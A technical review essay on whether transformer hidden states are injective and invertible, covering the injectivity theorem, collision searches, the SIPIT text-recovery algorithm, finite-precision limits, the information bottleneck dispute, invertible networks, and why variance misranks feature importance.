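Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers are injective for almost all settings of their weights. They also looked for counterexamples in real models and recovered texts from hidden states. The proof is about idealised models that compute with exact real numbers, so the experiments matter as much as the theorem.

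### The theorem and its proof

Take a decoder-only transformer (the kind that generates text from left to right) with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Draw its weights $\theta$ at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train it for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's state after the final layer for the prompt $s$. Then, with probability one,

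$$s\neq s' \implies r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta)$$

for all pairs of prompts up to the maximum length.

The proof first shows that the state is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series gives its value near any point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions and quotients, as long as no denominator is zero. A transformer with a smooth activation function is built entirely from such functions.

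A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the states of two prompts, $\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$, as a function of the weights. They rule out "zero everywhere" by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts differ in the last token, the researchers switch off attention and the MLPs, so that the state is the token's embedding plus a code for its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, the researchers set one attention head to copy the first mismatched token into the last position. The set of weights that give these two prompts the same state therefore has measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that give at least one pair the same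 state also has measure zero.

Whether different inputs produce different hidden states can depend on the activation function. Suppose a network has one weight $\theta$ and two possible inputs, $x=1$ and $x=2$. If the state is $\tanh(\theta x)$, the two inputs give the same state only at $\theta=0$. With ReLU, the state is $\max(0,\theta x)$, and both inputs give 0 for every negative $\theta$, which is half of all possible weights.

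After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the weights still have probability zero of being in the collision set. Each step replaces $\theta$ by $\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$, where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches volumes, is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. The probability therefore remains zero after one step, and the same argument applies to each later step.

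The theorem is about the final layer, but von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended it to the last token's state at each layer. For each layer, either some pair of prompts collides under every setting of the weights, or collisions occur only for a measure-zero set of weights. The second case holds at every layer, because the construction that separates two prompts needs only one layer of attention and the later layers can be set to add nothing. In exact arithmetic, the last token's state therefore determines the whole prompt after a single layer, for all weights outside that set. This suggests how weak a condition injectivity is, though the result may surprise readers who take "information" to mean something the network has worked out.

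### Where the assumptions fail

It is easy to build a transformer that isn't injective. If two vocabulary items have the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change the hidden states. If two position codes are identical and the remaining weights are tuned to suppress other signs of position, prompts that differ only at those positions produce the same hidden state. Random initialisation avoids such coincidences with probability one.

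Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models and found that all were real-analytic. But their list includes Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which send each token to the few "expert" networks with the highest scores. The choice of experts can switch abruptly as the weights change, so these models are not analytic and the theorem as stated does not cover them. An argument that treats each combination of experts separately would probably work, since the model is analytic while the choice of experts stays fixed.

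Nikolaou and colleagues prove the training step only for gradient descent on the full dataset or on batches. According to von Strauss, the argument extends to Adam, a more common optimiser, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which developers of large models commonly use.

The theorem can't rule out collisions in actual models, because computers store weights as floating-point numbers. There are finitely many of these, so the set of weights a computer can represent has measure zero, and every actual model could lie in the collision set. Nobody expects this, because there is no reason for the floating-point grid to line up with the collision set. The theorem also puts no lower limit on the distance between two states, which could be far smaller than a rounding error.

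### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed corpus called the Pile, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. They found no collisions at any layer. The smallest distances were far above $10^{-6}$, the threshold they chose for a collision:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
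|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 1.274 for Llama's last layer and 1.136 for Mistral's, so at least one set of numbers is wrong or comes from a different run. All of them are far from zero. The closest pairs the team inspected were nearly identical snippets of Python code, one with a few extra line breaks at the end.

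This test found no two prompts with the same state. If the prompts had fallen at random into only a billion distinct states, about five pairs would have collided. The result therefore suggests that there are more than a billion states, which means that a state carries at least about 30 bits of information about the prompt. A text of 20 random tokens has 312 bits, and the evidence that a state carries the other 282 is the theorem and the size of the gaps.

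The team also ran what it calls an exhaustive test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. It took the ten prompts whose states were closest to others, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model. If only continuations of the same prompt are compared, that figure is right for Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but the count for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is about 12.6 billion. *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog commentary that borrows the paper's title, accepts the theorem and treats the test result as a sanity check. It calls the test not truly exhaustive and the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

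A stronger objection to the exhaustive test is that the prompts in each comparison differ only in the last token, whose embedding enters the last state directly. Texts that end alike are harder to separate, because the difference between them can reach the last state only through attention. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested this case, by putting 10,000 different 50-token passages before the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two last states was 0.046 in the first layer, 0.733 in the middle layer and 6.227 in the last layer. This is good evidence that the last state retains some information from much earlier in the text. Two long texts that differ only in one early token would be even harder to separate, but random sampling almost never produces such a pair.

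### Do the distances grow, or only the vectors?

In all four models in the table, the smallest distance grows by a factor of about 100 or more from the first layer to the last. But hidden states also get longer with depth, and multiplying every vector by 10 makes all distances ten times larger without changing anything else. The growth in distance therefore doesn't by itself show that deeper layers separate texts better.

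Von Strauss separated the two effects, using 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, he computed the distance from each state to its nearest neighbour and took the first percentile, which is less sensitive than the minimum to a few unusually close pairs. These distances grew with depth, but stayed roughly stable once he divided them by the average length of the state vectors, so most of the growth comes from longer vectors.

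The choice between raw and normalised distance depends on the noise. Longer vectors are more robust to noise of a fixed size. Floating-point rounding error grows with the numbers being rounded, so normalised distance is the better guide for rounding, and by that measure deeper layers have little advantage.

He also reports that the distance between states per changed token shrinks as prompts get longer, and interprets this as contraction. I would not put much weight on this result when reading geometry profiles, because the measure divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the texts differ. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the ratio falls as texts get longer even if the distance stays the same.

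In a small experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues appended 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts and measured anisotropy, an ID estimate and the smallest distance between continuations at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. The ID estimate fell from 20.8 in the first layer to 15.6 in the eleventh, while the smallest distance rose from 1.85 to 3.92. Across layers, the smallest distance had a correlation of −0.60 with the ID estimate and 0.72 with anisotropy, so the closest continuations tended to be farther apart in layers with lower ID estimates and in more anisotropic layers.

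These correlations don't show that compression improves separation. They come from 12 layers, the distances are not normalised, and anything that changes steadily with depth will correlate with the length of the vectors. The correlation with anisotropy also depends heavily on the last layer, which is three times as anisotropic as any other. Without that layer, the published values give a correlation of about 0.43. The experiment is still a counterexample to the simple view that texts must be poorly separated where the ID estimate is low.

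### Recovering the text

An injective map has an inverse, but computing it may be infeasible. Nobody can try all $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens to see which one produces a given state.

SIPIT, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this by using the states at all positions. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For 20 tokens this takes at most $20\times 50{,}257$ trials, about a million instead of $10^{94}$. To save time, SIPIT also uses gradients to estimate which embedding would produce the observed state and tries the tokens with the closest embeddings first.

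SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Each prompt had 20 tokens; 90 were sentences and 10 were random strings. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. An earlier method that finds prompts by gradient descent, adapted for comparison, recovered none. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

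SIPIT's success confirms that the states of a layer taken together determine the text. It does not test whether the last state alone does, because SIPIT never has to extract earlier tokens from that state. Once the algorithm has recovered the first 19 tokens, it needs the 20th state only to identify the 20th token, which takes at most 15.6 bits. For the last state alone, the evidence is still the theorem and the collision tests. Nikolaou and colleagues state that recovery from a single final state is possible in principle, and they leave an efficient method to future work.

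*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studies a variant on GPT-2 Small. This method also works position by position from the last layer's states. It adjusts an embedding by gradient descent until the predicted state matches the observed one, and only then looks for a nearby real token. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. The failures were mostly common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions.

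These failures came from the search, not from a loss of function words in the hidden states. When the method chose a wrong token, that token produced a state visibly different from the observed one, so the observed state was still enough to rule out the wrong token. By the end of the text, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for correct recoveries. In a direct comparison in the same study, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts and was 27 to 47 times as fast. This is an independent replication, although on the same small model from 2019.

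### From hidden states to outputs

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extended the theorem to the model's output, the list of probabilities for the next token. Their proof sketch follows the same three steps: the output is analytic in the weights, some choice of weights gives two different prompts different probabilities, and training preserves this difference. They needed the result to show that a hidden instruction can in theory be identified from the data a model generates with it. They attach the same caveat about finite precision.

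The theorem is about the exact probabilities before the model picks a token, so different prompts can still get the same answer. Two prompts may both give "yes" a probability of about 0.98 and differ only in the ninth decimal place. According to the blog commentary, thousands of people posted screenshots of ChatGPT to "disprove" the original theorem by showing that different prompts get the same answer.

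### How many texts fit in a finite state

A hidden state is stored in a fixed number of bits, so it cannot hold the infinitely many digits of an exact real number. The slides for *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, by Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, point out that transformers operate on finitely many bits. A hidden state of fixed size can therefore take only finitely many values, and the map from inputs to hidden states cannot be injective if there are more possible inputs than values.

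Suppose a state has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each. That is 65,536 bits, so there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different states. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3.1, gives $\log_2 128{,}256\approx 16.97$ bits per token. Prompts outnumber states once their length exceeds

$$\frac{65{,}536}{16.97}\approx 3{,}860\ \text{tokens}.$$

Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible prompts than possible values of the last-token state at finite precision. Some prompts must therefore share a state, even if the theorem guarantees distinct states in exact arithmetic.

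The limit matters less for real text, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. If real text carries around 3 bits per token, one state has room for about 22,000 tokens of it. The limit also applies only to a single position. Each further token adds 17 bits to the text and 65,536 bits to the layer, so the layer as a whole always has room for the text. Every layer has the same width, so the limit is the same at every depth and can't explain a dip in a geometry profile.

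Storing states in a coarser number format makes collisions more likely. When von Strauss rounded stored states to 8 bits per entry, he found no collisions among his prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. He used one rounding scale per layer, set by the largest entry, so a few very large entries may have caused all the others to be rounded coarsely. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights to 4 or 8 bits. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances increased by a factor of between 1.5 and 5. These results are compatible because rounding the weights gives a slightly different model that still computes its states at higher precision, whereas rounding the states merges any that round to the same values.

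### How much noise recovery tolerates

If two states are 0.620 apart and noise moves one of them by less than 0.310, that state is still closer to its original position than to the other state, so matching it to the nearest candidate gives the right answer. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT recovers the input if the noise at each position is smaller than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would produce there. Von Strauss shows that half the smallest distance is also the exact limit for keeping all states distinct, because larger errors could move the two closest states to their midpoint.

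The guarantee covers the worst possible noise, and ordinary noise is much less harmful. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 6.4, some twenty times the limit of 0.310. But it confuses the two states only if it pushes one of them more than 0.310 toward the other, which happens about once in 1,000 tries. The rest of the noise is in directions that don't affect this choice. As with the two-direction code, telling the states apart depends on the gap between them relative to the noise along the line that joins them, and neither an ID estimate nor an anisotropy score measures that gap.

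### Undoing a single residual block

A separate question is whether a residual block is itself invertible on all vectors, including those that no text produces. The block maps a vector $x$ to $g(x)=x+f(x)$, where $f$ is the update. For an MLP, $x$ is the state at one position. For attention, $x$ must include the states at all positions, because the update at one position depends on the others.

It is if $f$ contracts distances, meaning that for some constant $c<1$ and all $x$ and $x'$,

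$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If $g(x)=x+f(x)$, two different vectors can merge only if their updates $f(x)$ cancel the whole difference between them. This can't happen when $f$ is a contraction, because the updates then differ by at most $c<1$ times the distance between the vectors. We can recover $x$ from $y=g(x)$ by starting with $x_0=y$ and repeating $x_{k+1}=y-f(x_k)$. Each round multiplies the error by at most $c$. For example, if $f(x)=x/2$ and $y=3$, the sequence is 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer, 2.

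Even then, the block can multiply distances by as little as $1-c$. With $c=0.5$, a stack of 32 blocks could shrink a difference by a factor of $2^{32}$, about 4 billion. The stack would still be invertible in exact arithmetic, but rounding may well make the inverse useless in 16-bit arithmetic.

Ordinary training does not force $f$ to be a contraction. A block may learn to erase the component of $x$ along some direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) with the update $f(x)=-(u\cdot x)\,u$. Along $u$ this update is as large as the component it cancels, so $c=1$, and the block maps all vectors that differ only along $u$ to the same output. But a block that fails the condition may still be invertible. The update $f(x)=-3x$ triples distances, yet dividing by $-2$ recovers $x$ from the output $x+f(x)=-2x$. Engineers who need invertible networks build invertibility into the architecture instead of relying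 on training to produce it.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't require invertible blocks. A block that erases a direction maps infinitely many vectors to the same output, but a model with a finite vocabulary and prompt length produces only finitely many states, and these may all differ in other directions. If they do, one can recover the erased component by working out from the rest of the state which text produced it.

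### Recoverable by search, but perhaps not readable or used

SIPIT recovers input text from hidden states in much the same way that an attacker recovers a short password from a stolen hash, the scrambled string that well-run websites compute from a password and store in its place. The attacker hashes every candidate password and compares the results with the stolen hash. This works even though no simple formula can compute even the first letter of the password from the hash. SIPIT needs the model's weights and many runs of the model, while a linear probe computes only one weighted sum and the next layer runs only once.

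The theorem also applies before training, so a transformer with random weights is as injective as a trained one, although it has learned nothing about language. Injectivity therefore doesn't show where a model represents what it has learned, or whether a property is easy or hard to read from a given layer. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes or inversion methods fail, the reason is not missing information. Within the limits of finite precision, this is true of Shannon information but not of usable information.

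Some of their own tests illustrate that a model can retain a difference between inputs without using it to predict the next word. They gave models translation and arithmetic exercises that had the same correct answer and varied only in the separator, such as a colon or an arrow. In Llama-3.1-8B, the final states for the translation exercises were always at least 4.2 apart. In the fox experiment, the final states retained differences between the 10,000 opening passages, but the predicted next word was always "dog".

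## Experiments on networks built to test compression

When researchers train a small network on an artificial task, they choose the features the network needs, so they can check whether a compressed layer has kept them all. They can't do this for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the features it needs to predict the next word.

### The information bottleneck dispute

The best-known experiment of this kind started the information bottleneck dispute outlined earlier. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks to sort patterns of 12 binary values into two classes. The 4,096 possible patterns are equally likely, so an input carries 12 bits, while its label carries about one. A network could therefore discard about 11 bits of the input and classify just as well.

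Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of the network from different starting weights. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the binned estimate of their information about the input then fell for thousands more. They argued that once the error is small, the updates to the weights are mostly noise, which makes the weights drift in ways that wipe out details of the input that don't affect the label. They believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also reduced the information about the label, which fits badly with that belief.

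In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the original code and got the same two phases. They then changed one part of the experiment at a time.

| Change | Estimated information about the input |
|---|---|
| ReLU units instead of tanh | Rose throughout training in the ReLU layers |
| Updates computed from the whole training set, with no random sampling | Fell in tanh networks, as before |
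| Only 30% of the data, so that the tanh network overfitted modestly | Fell anyway |
| Bins spaced evenly over each unit's input instead of its output | Did not fall in most layers |
| Bins as fine as the computer's own number format | Stayed at 12 bits in most layers |

The second row undermines the explanation by random drift, and the third undermines the link to good generalisation. The last two rows matter most for hidden states because they concern tanh networks like the original ones. Changing only the bins removed most of the compression.

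A single tanh unit shows how binning can make its output appear to lose information. Suppose the input $x$ is a standard normal variable and the output, $\tanh(wx)$, is sorted into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The two end bins contain all outputs beyond about ±0.933. About 9% of inputs land in them when $w=1$, 87% when $w=10$, and 99% when $w=100$. As the weight grows during training, the information in the binned output therefore approaches 1 bit, even though the exact output still determines $x$.

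One loss of information was real. Towards the end of training, the estimate at machine precision fell in the smallest layers, which are nearest the output, because tanh had pushed some outputs so close to ±1 that the number format rounded them to the same value. An experimenter who used 30 bins could not have distinguished this rounding loss from the apparent losses in the other layers.

Saxe and colleagues also tested a task in which a network should ignore part of its input. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not, and calculated the information in the hidden layer as if noise of a fixed size had been added to it. The information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the total information about the input kept rising. Measuring only the total would therefore not have shown that the network was suppressing irrelevant information.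 An estimate of the information in a layer can also fall when none has been lost.

Their choice of noise was arbitrary, as they point out. If a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, dividing $w_1$ by 10 and multiplying $w_2$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But with a standard normal input and noise of variance 1 on the hidden value, reducing $w_1$ from 10 to 1 lowers the hidden value's information about the input from 3.3 bits to 0.5.

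According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), the original authors disputed the critics' method of estimating mutual information during the public review of the 2018 version. That paper also reports both phases, using its own estimator. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the thesis of the original paper's first author, reprints the claim that training has two phases. But the claim can only make sense for a network with some noise. In a deterministic tanh network, the true mutual information is constant or infinite, so a better estimator can't support the claim.

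### Noise inside the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) built networks to test compression. They added noise to every hidden unit during and after training, so each layer received the noisy output of the one before.

They first checked that small amounts of noise did not fundamentally change the network. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, an image classifier made an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. At the lower noise levels, the hidden states also resembled those of the noiseless network.

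Their smallest example has one tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and the input 3 to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs are the same and carry no information. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and they carry 2 bits once all four can be distinguished. Further training pushes the first three outputs towards −1, until the differences between them are smaller than the noise. Only the group of three can then be distinguished from the fourth output, which reduces the information to 0.81 bits.

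With much larger noise, the three outputs in the first class are never distinguishable, so the information rises as the two classes separate and never falls. Whether the unit "compresses" its input therefore depends on both the noise level and how the outputs move.

The same mechanism operated in the larger network from the original dispute, which reached 97% accuracy with a little noise added. In its fifth layer, the information about the input began to fall around epoch 80, when states from the same class started to cluster. Goldfeld and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented most units from saturating. The clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Accuracy was 98%, so compression was evidently not necessary for good classification.

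Goldfeld and colleagues also corrected Saxe and colleagues by showing that compression can occur without units saturating. In a small example with leaky ReLU units, which never saturate, the states of one class still clustered and the information fell. The information also fell in a purely linear network, partly because the layers projected the states into fewer dimensions. The intuition about low dimension is right in that case, because squeezing inputs into fewer dimensions makes some of them harder to tell apart when the noise has a fixed size.

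With noise, the question is therefore how many inputs a reader with a given amount of error can distinguish, rather than whether two inputs have different states. Applying this to a language model would require specifying the source and size of the error. A noise level that Goldfeld and colleagues chose for a network with layers of 12 units or fewer is no basis for estimating rounding error in a layer with 4,096 units.

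Width also affects whether clustering lowers the entropy of a layer's binned outputs. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each unit's output in a noiseless MNIST classifier into two bins, negative and positive. The entropy in the hidden layers stayed at about 9.21 nats throughout training, which is the maximum for 10,000 images, so nearly every image still had its own pattern of signs. Yet in the third layer, the entropy of most individual units fell during training, and images of the same digit lay closer together than images of different digits. That layer has 128 units and therefore $2^{128}$ possible sign patterns, so 10,000 images can cluster without sharing a pattern.

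### An image classifier that cannot discard its input

Networks might still have had to discard information to solve harder problems than these. Around 2018, many researchers believed that image classifiers worked by discarding everything irrelevant to the class, partly because images were difficult to reconstruct from the networks' hidden states. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested this in *i-RevNet* by building a classifier that could not discard any information before its final step.

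The design splits each representation into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde x$. Leaving out some reshuffling of entries, a block computes

$$x_{j+1}=\tilde x_j,\qquad \tilde x_{j+1}=x_j+F(\tilde x_j).$$

One half of the block's input, $\tilde x_j$, passes through unchanged, and $F(\tilde x_j)$ is added to the other half. To run the block backwards, one recomputes $F(\tilde x_j)$ from the unchanged half and subtracts it. For example, if $F$ squares its argument, the pair $(5, 2)$ becomes $(2, 9)$, and $9-2^2$ recovers the 5. This works even though squaring is not invertible, so $F$ can be any network. Ordinary classifiers also shrink the image as it passes through the layers, which loses pixels. The i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into extra channels, which shrinks the image while keeping the total number of values the same.

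Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One pads its early representation with zeros to make the layers wider. The other has exactly as many numbers in every layer as in the image, about 150,000.

| Network | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 50 layers | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, a partly reversible design | 25.2% | 28 million |
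| i-RevNet with wider layers | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet with constant width | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wider i-RevNet has the same error rate as the ordinary ResNet, but seven times as many parameters. An i-RevNet of about the same size as the ResNet has an error rate 2 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues thought more engineering could narrow this gap, since they had not searched widely for good settings. Invertibility may raise the error rate modestly, but it does not stop a network from solving a hard classification problem. The i-RevNet's layers determine the image completely up to the final averaging and projection onto the classes.

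Its geometry nevertheless changed in the way people had associated with discarding information. Jacobsen and colleagues report that, with depth, the representations progressively contract and the classes become easier to separate with a linear boundary. The distances that contract are those between images whose differences don't matter for the class. Linearly usable information about the class increases from layer to layer, while Shannon information about the image stays the same.

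The contraction makes the inverse very sensitive to small changes in the representation along many directions. Jacobsen and colleagues nevertheless report that rounding errors in their explicit inverse were insignificant. Someone who tried to invert the network by a generic numerical method, without the backward formula, would find it much harder and might well conclude that the information was lost.

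The i-RevNet is invertible by design, but ordinary classifiers may not be. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reports an attempt to reconstruct inputs from the features of ordinary ResNets, using the iteration for contractive blocks described earlier. The reconstruction worked after training on MNIST but failed after training on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. The paper concludes that invertibility without added constraints is unlikely but possible. The failure does not prove that the CIFAR network has no inverse, because the iteration can also fail on a block that has one. But it does mean that we can't assume the i-RevNet result holds for other image networks. For transformers, the injectivity theorem gives a separate reason to expect that distinct texts keep distinct states.

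### Two features that matter equally

The i-RevNet keeps all the information in its input, including much that it never uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied the opposite case, in which the network has to use every feature of interest. They trained a small multilayer perceptron with two outputs on strings of 32 binary inputs. One output gave an easy feature, the value of a single input. The other gave a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The remaining 27 inputs were distractors. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new strings.

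The researchers then looked at the layer just before the outputs. For each feature $f$ they predicted the layer's state $\phi$ from the value of the feature by linear regression, and computed

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert Wf-\phi\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert\phi\rVert^2},$$

with the average state subtracted from $\phi$ beforehand. This is the share of the layer's variance that the feature accounts for. The regression runs in the opposite direction from a linear probe, which predicts the feature from the state. In the two-direction code $(10a, 0.1b)$, a probe reads $b$ without error, but $b$ accounts for 0.01% of the variance.

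Training produced a milder version of that code. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The network's final step was a linear readout of one binary answer for each feature. With only two outputs, that step can use at most two directions of the layer. One of the two it needed therefore belonged to the feature with only about 5% of the variance, and much of the remaining variance had no effect on the answers.

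To confirm that the network used the hard feature's direction, the researchers pushed states along it. They could flip the network's answer about the hard feature for every test string without changing any answer about the easy one, unless the push was extremely large. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller push than flipping answers about the easy one. Low variance probably makes a feature easier to disturb, but it did not make this feature unimportant.

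### Why one feature gets more variance

A linear probe can read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained network, and it is the first feature the network finishes learning. More surprisingly, its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature.

To separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways. It may encode intermediate steps, such as whether two particular inputs are both on, which a regression from the final odd-or-even value does not capture. When the researchers counted the variance due to all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs,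 the gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together, but vanished or slightly reversed in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

A feature present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network computed both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network learns common features earlier. But some of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A binary feature with frequency $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. Even if both shifted the state by the same distance, the rare one would account for only about a third as much variance.

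The group also trained small transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features in sequence. In the decoder, which produces the answers, simpler features again accounted for more variance, as did features reported earlier. The position of an answer had little effect in the encoder, which reads the string. In another task, transformers classified strings of nested brackets. The depth of nesting accounted for the most variance at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket accounted for the most at the end of the decoder. The feature that accounts for the most variance can therefore differ between layers of the same model, even when the model has to report both features.

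The bias towards easy features has exceptions. In ResNets trained to identify an object's colour, texture and shape, shape accounted for the most variance, even though the networks learned it most slowly. In the multilayer perceptrons trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units), the hard feature eventually accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. In all these cases, a feature's share of the variance depended on factors other than its importance to the task.

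### What PCA and similarity analysis miss

A plot of the two leading principal components of the network from the first experiment would show two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign that the network computes anything else. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature with perfect accuracy, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components.

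Using PCA to count effective dimensions can lead to the same mistake. If the hard feature accounts for 5% of the variance, the components that explain 90% of the variance may leave it out. The network would then fail half of its task on states reduced to those components, even though they approximate the original states well by the usual standard.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, has a related problem. For each of two systems, it computes the distances between the states for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that inputs with similar states in one system tend to have similar states in the other. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on just one. The network trained on both was very similar to those that computed only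 the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one, even though it computed both. Networks trained on the same hard features were sometimes less similar to one another than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, as the group had done in 2024, gave similar results, so the problem is not confined to Euclidean distance.

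Variance does affect later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the hidden states, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were strongly predictive, the new classifiers relied more on the easy one because of its high variance. This does not mean that the easy feature was more important to the original network.

### From toy tasks to language models

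The i-RevNet shows that a layer can contract without losing the input, and the networks of Lampinen and colleagues show that a feature can be essential to the task while accounting for little variance. These counterexamples are enough to refute the opposite general claims, but they don't establish how often such cases occur. There is a particular reason to be careful about guessing that frequency for large language models.

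Lampinen and colleagues made their features equally important by design, so importance could not explain the differences in variance. But the design also removed any connection between importance and variance that ordinary training might create. Features in a language model are not equally important, because some help with nearly every word and others with very few. The 2024 paper mentions a study of ResNets trained on ImageNet in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. If language models are similar, ranking features by variance would mislead less often than it did in the toy networks.

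Finding the exceptions is harder in a language model than in the toy task, where the researchers knew that the hard feature existed and could search for it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions don't remove this difficulty, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as PCA and regression, which favour high-variance features. They suggest starting from a fuller account of the system's behaviour. If a model reliably does something that none of the directions found so far can explain, researchers still have something to look for, even if it accounts for very little of the variance.

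## Probes and ablations in trained language models

Researchers can look for a feature, such as whether a statement is true, in a layer of a trained language model. They can train a probe to read the feature from the layer, or alter the layer and see whether the model's output changes. If variance measured information, both tests would find little in directions with little variance.

### The variance along a probe direction

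A linear probe for a yes-or-no property scores each state $h$ with a weighted sum, $w\cdot h$. The weights form a vector and therefore pick out a direction in the space of states. To find how much variance that direction holds, scale $w$ to length 1, project every state onto it, and divide the variance of the results by the total:

$$\text{share}(w)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot h)}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

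The shares of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average share in 4,096 dimensions is 0.024%.

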